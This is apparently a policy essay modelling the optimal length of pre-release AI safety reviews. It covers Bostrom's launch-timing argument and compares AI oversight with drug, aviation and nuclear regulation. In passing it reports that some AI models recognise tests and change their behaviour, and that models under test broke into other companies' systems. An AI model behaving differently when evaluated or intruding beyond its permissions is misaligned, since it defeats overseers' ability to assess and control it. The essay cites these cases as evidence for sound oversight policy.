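The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that half of all tested drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best standard for the same trial would be about 8.5 percent, still more than three times the usual figure. Earlier evidence about a drug can replace this guess. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the FDA now offers guidance on statistical methods that combine such evidence with the results of a new trial.

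### A simple model of review length

No one has comparable data on harm from AI, so the following model is only an illustration with invented numbers.

An AI model has a serious flaw with probability p, and releasing it with the flaw would cause harm H. A review of length T finds the flaw with probability 1 − exp(−T/τ), and the developer then fixes it. The time τ describes how fast the testers work: after a review of that length, they have a 63 percent chance of having found the flaw. Each week of delay costs the public b in lost benefits. The expected total cost is

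C(T) = pH × exp(−T/τ) + bT.

Another day of review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected harm than the delay costs. The two are equal at

T* = τ ln(pH/(bτ)).

If pH is smaller than bτ, delay costs more than it saves from the start, and the best length is zero.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would do $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm, pH, is $1 billion. Suppose also that delay costs $100 million a week and τ is two weeks. The best review then lasts 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2 weeks.

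| Expected harm without review (pH) | Best length in weeks | Chance of missing the flaw | Cost of delay | Remaining expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | 100% | None | $100 million |
| $1 billion | 3.2 | 20% | $322 million | $200 million |
| $10 billion | 7.8 | 2% | $782 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 12.4 | 0.2% | $1,243 million | $200 million |

Each tenfold increase in harm justifies only 4.6 more weeks of review, because every 4.6 weeks of testing cuts the chance of missing the flaw by 90%.

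Getting the length slightly wrong matters little. When pH is $1 billion, a 30-day review, like the one in the American order, would cost only $24 million more than a review of the best length. Larger errors cost more if the review is too short than if it is too long. A review two weeks too short costs an extra $144 million, compared with $74 million for one two weeks too long. An authority unsure of the best length should therefore lean towards a longer review.

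Faster testing helps more than a perfectly chosen deadline. If testers worked twice as fast, the best review would last 2.3 weeks, and the total cost would fall from $522 million to $330 million. If τ were longer than ten weeks, the best review length under the formula would be zero, because testers would find too little to justify the wait. The model would still be just as dangerous, so the authority would need better tests or some other protection.

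### Repeated flaws, rivals and recalls

The formula assumes a single flaw, but in practice finding one can be a sign that there are more. Suppose testers think a model has either one serious flaw or ten, with equal probability, and they have a 39 percent chance of finding each flaw in a week. If they find three in the first week, they know that seven remain. If they find none, they can be 99 percent sure that there is only one. A fixed deadline would end the review on the same day in both cases. Extending the review each time testers find something serious would make more sense.

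Competitors affect both the harm a review prevents and the benefits the public loses to delay. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model without a review, holding back the first one prevents less harm. If it prevents half as much, the best review length falls from 3.2 weeks to 1.8. But the public can also get many of the same benefits from the competitor's model, so it loses less from the delay. If that loss also halves, the best length returns to 3.2 weeks. The company under review loses customers every week, so it will want a shorter review than is best for the public.

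*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It separately tracks how soon attackers and defenders could get a substitute. A head start helps defenders who install their protection before the general release. In the paper's formula, defenders' chance of installing it in time rises like the testers' chance of finding a flaw, so the early weeks help most.

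A country can also lose its lead by waiting. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader whose rival is six months behind can pause for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. This figure follows from the model's assumption that catching up takes 12 months, so it is not independent evidence.

The ability to undo a release matters even more. If a developer could withdraw a flawed model fast enough to prevent nine-tenths of the damage, the expected harm, pH, would fall to $100 million, and it would be best to release the model without any prior review. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within days, but no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a model released for download needs a longer review.

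### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that waiting has a value of its own when people cannot undo a decision and expect to learn more.

Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley for a dam. The dam is equally likely to bring a net gain of $100 million or, if rare species live there, a net loss of $80 million. Building now is worth $10 million on average. Waiting a year reduces the value of the dam by $5 million, but by then biologists will know whether rare species live there. The government will build only if there are none, so waiting is worth half of $95 million, or $47.5 million, on average, which is more than building now.

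Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that this result assumes the information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn about AI's harms from its use. Waiting then teaches them nothing, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. Gans finds the case for faster adoption stronger when people can reverse it.

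The dam calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose an AI product has the same possible gain and loss as the dam, and withdrawing it in time would limit the loss to $20 million.

| How people learn about the harm | Can they withdraw the product? | Value of starting now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As time passes | No | $10 million | $47.5 million |
| Only from use | No | $10 million | $5 million |
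| As time passes | Yes | $40 million | $47.5 million |
| Only from use | Yes | $40 million | $35 million |

In this example, waiting wins whenever time alone brings knowledge, and starting now wins whenever only use does.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, are closer to Arrow and Fisher. In their model, society learns about a technology's risks over time, and it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because an early mistake would do more harm. Companies adopt too fast because they don't pay for all the damage they cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman favour a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

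Both sides may be right about different harms. The *Economic Policy* paper *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to judge without real use. Laboratory tests can't show how ten years with an AI tutor will affect children, for example. But testers can measure a model's skill at hacking before release, and waiting for real use to reveal that danger could allow an attack on a hospital. Gans's argument is therefore weak for the dangers that Amodei wants governments to test for.

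A limited trial can combine the two ways of learning. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company deciding whether to adopt AI. Greater uncertainty raises the value of waiting and of running a small pilot, because the company can still back out if it learns something unfavorable, but it does not raise the value of committing at once. Releasing an AI model to a few vetted users gives governments a similar chance to learn before committing, if they can still stop the wider release.

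Caution can also do permanent harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible. For example, a patient may die waiting for a cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument about AI on such deaths.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a safe superintelligence could stop ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching a superintelligence now would therefore lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If success added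 only 20 years, that limit would fall to 33 percent.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the danger over time and calculates the best moment to launch:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the initial chance that a launch kills everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research lowers it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. The formula has the same logarithmic form as the one for review length, with deaths during the wait as the cost of delay.

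| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits look moderate, but the risks at launch look high. If research cuts the danger by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the chance that the AI kills everyone has fallen to about 19 percent, however high it was at first. If research cuts the danger by 50 percent a year, the best time is when that chance has fallen to about 3 percent. In Bostrom's model, slower safety research therefore means launching at a higher risk, just as slower testing makes the best review shorter.

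Bostrom expects research to go fastest in the weeks and months after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and pausing before full deployment: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei would slow down earlier, because he thinks current models misbehave in ways worth studying. If researchers can learn as much from these models as he thinks, some of the safety gains that Bostrom expects later are available now.

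When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on the results, coming sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or by letting chips and methods improve so much that progress is explosive once the pause ends.

### Who counts, and who decides

Bostrom's calculation counts only people already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations and most of what people want beyond their own well-being. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit says that Bostrom's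 comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide. Another critic argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality.

Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this viewpoint as the whole truth, and that its results can inform a choice no matter who makes it. He also says governments act more as if they served their current citizens than all possible future people. That fairly describes much public spending, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent. A patient can refuse an operation that would probably lengthen their life, but people who object to superintelligence would bear the risk anyway.

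The length of the wait depends heavily on whose lives count. If human extinction were a thousand times worse than the loss to people now alive, Bostrom's formula would add about 66 years to the wait when research cuts the danger by 10 percent a year, and about ten years when research cuts it by half each year. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people should accept more.

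### If nobody knows how fast safety research works

Using any of these formulas requires knowing how quickly waiting makes AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without that knowledge. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1 percent, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up.

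In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so the danger must halve almost six times. If a laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development can take at most 30 months, so the regulator can't keep its promises on both safety and development time if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

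Gan proposes doing the safety research first. Because computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, a laboratory that starts development a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for more safety work. One plan of this kind reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 percent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 8 percent figure is no more reliable.

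In Gan's model, AI systems already in use can still cause a catastrophe during a pause. Better evidence about safety research would shorten the delay and reduce customers' losses. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, the laboratory could keep both promises by first spending 7.5 months on safety, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value instead of 13 percent.

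## Which lessons from other sectors hold for AI

We have few of the numbers needed to use such formulas for AI, so people mostly argue from precedent. They tend to borrow one feature of an older system, such as the FDA's veto over new drugs, and leave out the rest.

| Review | Trigger | Reviewer | Time limit | Actual duration | If time runs out | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental impact statement | Federal action with significant effects | The agency responsible for the action | 2 years | Median of 2.2 years in 2024 | No automatic result | A major change can require a supplement |
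| US reactor licence | Any commercial reactor | NRC | 18 months, ordered but not yet in a rule | 23 to 74 months in three cases | No automatic result | Licence amendment |
| New US drug | Any new medicine | FDA | Target of 10 months after filing, or 6 for priority drugs | Average of 19 months in 2001, over all rounds | Application stays pending | New uses and doses need approval |
| US medical device, 510(k) route | Device much like one on sale | FDA | Target of 90 days on the FDA's clock | Shared target of 112 calendar days | Application stays pending | New clearance, or a change plan |
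| US airliner | New or changed design | FAA and the manufacturer's representatives | None for the FAA | 3 to 5 years for a derivative, 5 to 9 for a new type | Application expires, normally after 5 years | Amended certificate |
| Chinese chatbot | Any public service | Developer, then the internet regulator | No known limit | About 2 to 5 months | Service stays offline | Developer judges whether an update matters |
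| US frontier model | Skill at hacking | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days of early access | At least 12 days for GPT-5.6 | Developer may release | Rules are secret |
| EU general-purpose model | 10^25 operations | Developer; the AI Office may evaluate | None for the office | No data | Developer may release | Developer updates its safety report |

None of the approval regimes in the table treats an agency's silence as consent. American drug law once did, but Congress changed it after thalidomide. The rules on changes after approval are loosest for the products that change fastest. A reactor's owner needs a licence amendment for a significant change, while a Chinese developer decides for itself whether a new version of its chatbot counts as significant.

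### Review time in product generations

The same review time can suit one product and not another because the interval between product generations varies. The table divides the length of each review by that interval, using Anthropic's 2026 average for the AI rows.

| Product and review | Length of review | Interval between generations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power line, environmental statement | 2 years | 40 years or more | 0.05 or less |
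| Boeing 737 MAX, certification | About 5 years | About 16 years | 0.3 |
| AI model, American window | 30 days | 76 days | 0.4 |
| AI model, Chinese filing | 2 to 5 months | 76 days | 0.8 to 2 |
| AI model, standard drug target | 12 months | 76 days | 4.8 |
| AI model, reactor limit | 18 months | 76 days | 7.2 |
| AI model, environmental limit | 2 years | 76 days | 9.6 |

A two-year review is tolerable for a power line because the line will still be useful when the review ends and will then run for decades. An AI model would probably be obsolete by the end of such a review. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against prior approval, says that models often "come and go in just 10-15 months".

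If a developer submitted every model, the ratio would also equal the average number of its models under review at once. An agency with enough staff could review nine or ten in parallel, and the public would still get a new model every 76 days, but each would be two years old. If METR's trend continued, the developer's newest internal model could complete tasks about 100 times as long as the best public model could. A long review before sale would therefore give developers sole access to the most powerful systems.

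The ratio depends on what triggers a review as well as how long the review takes. If an authority reviewed only the first model at each new level of danger, and developers reached a new level once a year, a 30-day review would have a ratio of 0.08, not far from the power line's.

### How well each sector matches

Every patient on a given medicine takes the same molecule, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of them. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to other software, and either step can change how dangerous it is. Medical software with a change plan is the best match for a product that keeps changing, but only if the product has a single use.

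The FDA now faces this problem because some devices contain general-purpose models. In a discussion paper in August, the FDA (2026) asked for advice on assessing such devices before and after sale. One proposal, which a lawyer explains in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), would let the developer of the underlying model file confidential information with the agency. The maker of a gel capsule can already do this for drugs that use its capsule. Under the proposal, the agency could consult one file for many devices, though the file would be of little use unless it was kept up to date.

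Aviation has the clearest measure of acceptable risk, a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for a public process to set comparable limits for high-risk AI and says that no major jurisdiction has done so. China's 90 percent rule for chatbot answers is a partial exception, but it barely covers dangerous abilities. Drug review may be a better guide, because the FDA has no single limit and accepts severe side effects in a medicine for a deadly disease. It can do that only because companies must prove that their drugs work, which AI developers don't have to do for their systems.

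Drug reviewers also know where to look for harm. They have measured liver damage for decades, for example, and a drug can't change its effects because it is being tested. Some AI models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Carpenter and Ezell find a closer parallel in regulators' stress tests of banks, which cover only disasters that someone has thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

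Hacking is easier to test for than most dangers. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't, which makes a workable legal threshold possible. The argument is convincing when the model succeeds, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence of what the model can't do.

Other harms appear only after months of use, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot companion. For this reason, *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring after release. But it also cites a finding that only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for such monitoring, so borrowing the FDA's rules would not be enough.

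AI models can be dangerous before they are released. They are worth stealing, while few people would want to steal a drug that was shelved after failing in development. In 2026, models under test also broke into other companies' systems. The best precedent for managing these risks is the FDA's 30-day wait before the first human trial, which applies to a dangerous step within development. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise takes the FDA as its model for controlling development, and the FAA as its model for certification. But outsiders know when a drug trial is happening because it needs patients and doctors, while an AI company can put a new model to work on its own computers without telling anyone.

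Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's computers resembles grounding a type of aircraft, since one order reaches every copy. It can be much easier than withdrawing a drug, which can involve a long dispute, as it did with Makena. None of the sectors offers a good match for published weights, though, because pills run out and airlines can park their aircraft, while people who have downloaded the weights can keep using and copying them.

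AI oversight is staffed most like the FAA's overstretched office at Boeing. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Britain's aviation regulator had more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator about 700, compared with the European AI Office's 36 evaluators. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The FAA took work back from Boeing, but an AI agency with a few dozen evaluators could not do the same with even one large developer.

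### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016, and in 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Three longer studies followed within about a year, before any government had held back an American model. Events have since tested many of their claims.

*Safe before sale*, a report by a British research institute, drew on interviews with 20 experts. It concluded that general-purpose models could be as dangerous as the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It recommended that developers give notice of large training runs and prove a model safe before selling it, with a second approval for high-risk uses. It also cautioned that compliance would be expensive, which favours big companies, and that the FDA is used to judging products in narrow settings.

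The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) doubted that approval would work for the underlying models, because nobody can list all their possible harms in advance, and thought the FDA's methods suited finished applications better. It also stressed that approval makes companies produce evidence, a benefit that debates about delay tend to miss. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski argues that much of the knowledge about how drugs work exists because a regulator demanded it.

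Carpenter and Ezell give the most careful account of what approval requires. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. For this to work, a regulator must be able to:

- identify the product and the companies that make it
- measure the risks with reliable tests
- see whether companies have done the tests
- detect anyone who develops or sells a product without permission.

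The drug industry largely meets these conditions, partly because doctors and insurers help keep unapproved medicines out of use. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met them yet. Their biggest concerns were enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for a catastrophe. They did not consider the obstacles permanent, since the FDA's powers grew over decades. Its 1906 founding law let the government remove bad drugs from sale but gave it no veto over new ones. *Certified Safe* (2024) was more favourable to approval but also recommended that governments prepare first.

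The veto also changes how companies behave before the regulator makes any decision. A drug company that will need approval for its next product has a reason to treat the regulator well now. This incentive should be stronger for an AI developer, which may seek approval for a new model in eleven weeks.

Some of these judgements no longer hold. In July 2024 AI Now called pre-market enforcement of any kind "a distant prospect", but within two years the American government was deciding when the public could use GPT-5.6. AI Now found that regulators lose much of their power once a product is on sale, but that was not true of Fable 5. The European Union has adopted a version of the notice that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed for large training runs, but without an approval step.

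Carpenter and Ezell's doubts have held up better. They warned that models might behave well only during tests, and that more efficient training could let smaller organisations build powerful models that regulators would struggle to detect. Models now recognise tests, and more efficient training has already weakened California's threshold. The dispute over where approval belongs is partly unresolved. Officials can test an underlying model for a few severe dangers such as hacking, as the Ada Lovelace Institute hoped, but AI Now's objection still applies to a general finding that a model is safe.

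Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, revived the proposal in May 2026 when he said models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The June order ruled out compulsory licensing, but Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, still called for an FDA-style system in October (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

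### The case against prior approval

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* answers Hassett with the history of beta blockers. The FDA approved propranolol, an early one, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not allow its use for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. It argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do even more harm because such a model can speed up work in every field. Start-ups and universities might not survive the wait, though large companies could.

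The argument about lives is strong, and it applies to any review that holds back a useful model. But the essay also compares a model's life of 10 to 15 months with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. Most of those years come before the FDA's review begins, though critics can fairly reply that the FDA requires the trials. Carpenter and Ezell agree that the main burden of approval is the testing before the decision. For AI, the burden would therefore depend less on the length of the official review period than on how much testing the authority required before the review began.

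Opponents also doubted that review would stay voluntary. On the day of the June order, ICLE warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the process could become a de facto barrier that favours established companies. A barrier did emerge that month, but established companies were the first to face it.

### How analogies mislead policy

Hassett's comparison to the FDA suggested a civilian agency that would judge whether a product was safe for the public. The draft order instead had the NSA evaluate models in secret and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Görgen (2026) notes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the FDA works under a public statute and that companies can challenge its decisions in court. The comparison therefore made the plan look stricter and more open than it was. Even Trump thought the draft "could have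 been a blocker", although developers would have been free to ignore it.

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon and electricity. He argues that each draws attention to some policies and away from others. Treating AI as a product, for instance, leads lawmakers to product-safety law, which misses dangers during development. Maas cites an experiment in which people who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour public-health measures than those who read about it as a "beast", though most people in both groups preferred policing.

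Maas advises asking what a comparison leaves out and which other comparison would fit the same feature. He also warns that a legal definition can go out of date even if nobody uses a metaphor. In the 1990s, American export rules defined "high-performance computers" by a threshold that allowed far too little for changes in the technology. California's computing threshold for AI has started to go out of date in the same way.

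*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that comparing AI to nuclear technology was often most useful as a warning or a source of new ideas, not as a template. Hatz adds that AI may change so quickly that the most relevant analogy shifts before researchers have finished studying the last one. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that policy fails when it treats AI as only a tool, because AI systems shape society in ways that nobody fully controls. Even if that is right, legislators still have to decide what triggers a review, who conducts it and when it must end, and the only experience with those decisions comes from older technologies.

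### "Other risky technologies wait years, so AI should too"

The core of this argument is sound. Societies accept long waits when a mistake could kill many people, even for products as useful as medicines. Leading AI developers say their own products could cause a catastrophe, so they can't easily claim an exemption on the grounds that AI is useful too.

However, official review accounts for only part of those years. The federal environmental study of the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line took a quarter of the project's total time. Drug trials last for years because diseases and side effects develop slowly, whereas a test of an AI's hacking skill can give results in hours or weeks. The precedents therefore support waiting until the important evidence has been gathered, which for some AI dangers may take less than a month. No practical wait before release would be long enough to reveal social harms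 that develop slowly.

Many of the strict review systems were reactions to disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States made drug approval compulsory only after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and tightened aviation standards after a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The length of these reviews may therefore reflect public anger as well as careful design. This history also weakens the case for waiting until something goes wrong before regulating AI.

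### "Review would do to AI what it did to nuclear power"

Regulation made American reactors more expensive, especially after Three Mile Island. But slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged orders, and construction at Vogtle took far longer than the review. Nobody knows how many reactors the country would have built under lighter rules.

Delay also hurts a reactor's owner more than it hurts an AI developer. An unfinished reactor earns nothing while interest on its loans builds up. An AI developer can keep selling its previous model and use the new one internally during the review. Government oversight also doesn't always hold back an industry. China's AI industry has grown quickly even though its chatbots need clearance before launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that industry leaders championed the American aviation law of 1926 because they thought aircraft needed federal safety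 standards to reach their full commercial potential.

The most useful nuclear warning is about requirements that change midway, a problem much like the uncertainty that Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June 2026. An AI authority could publish its procedure in advance and, except in urgent danger, apply new tests only to models that developers submit later. At Anthropic's pace of releases, it would have to wait only about eleven weeks for the next model, whereas a nuclear regulator that exempts existing plants from a new rule may have to accept the old standard for 40 years or more.
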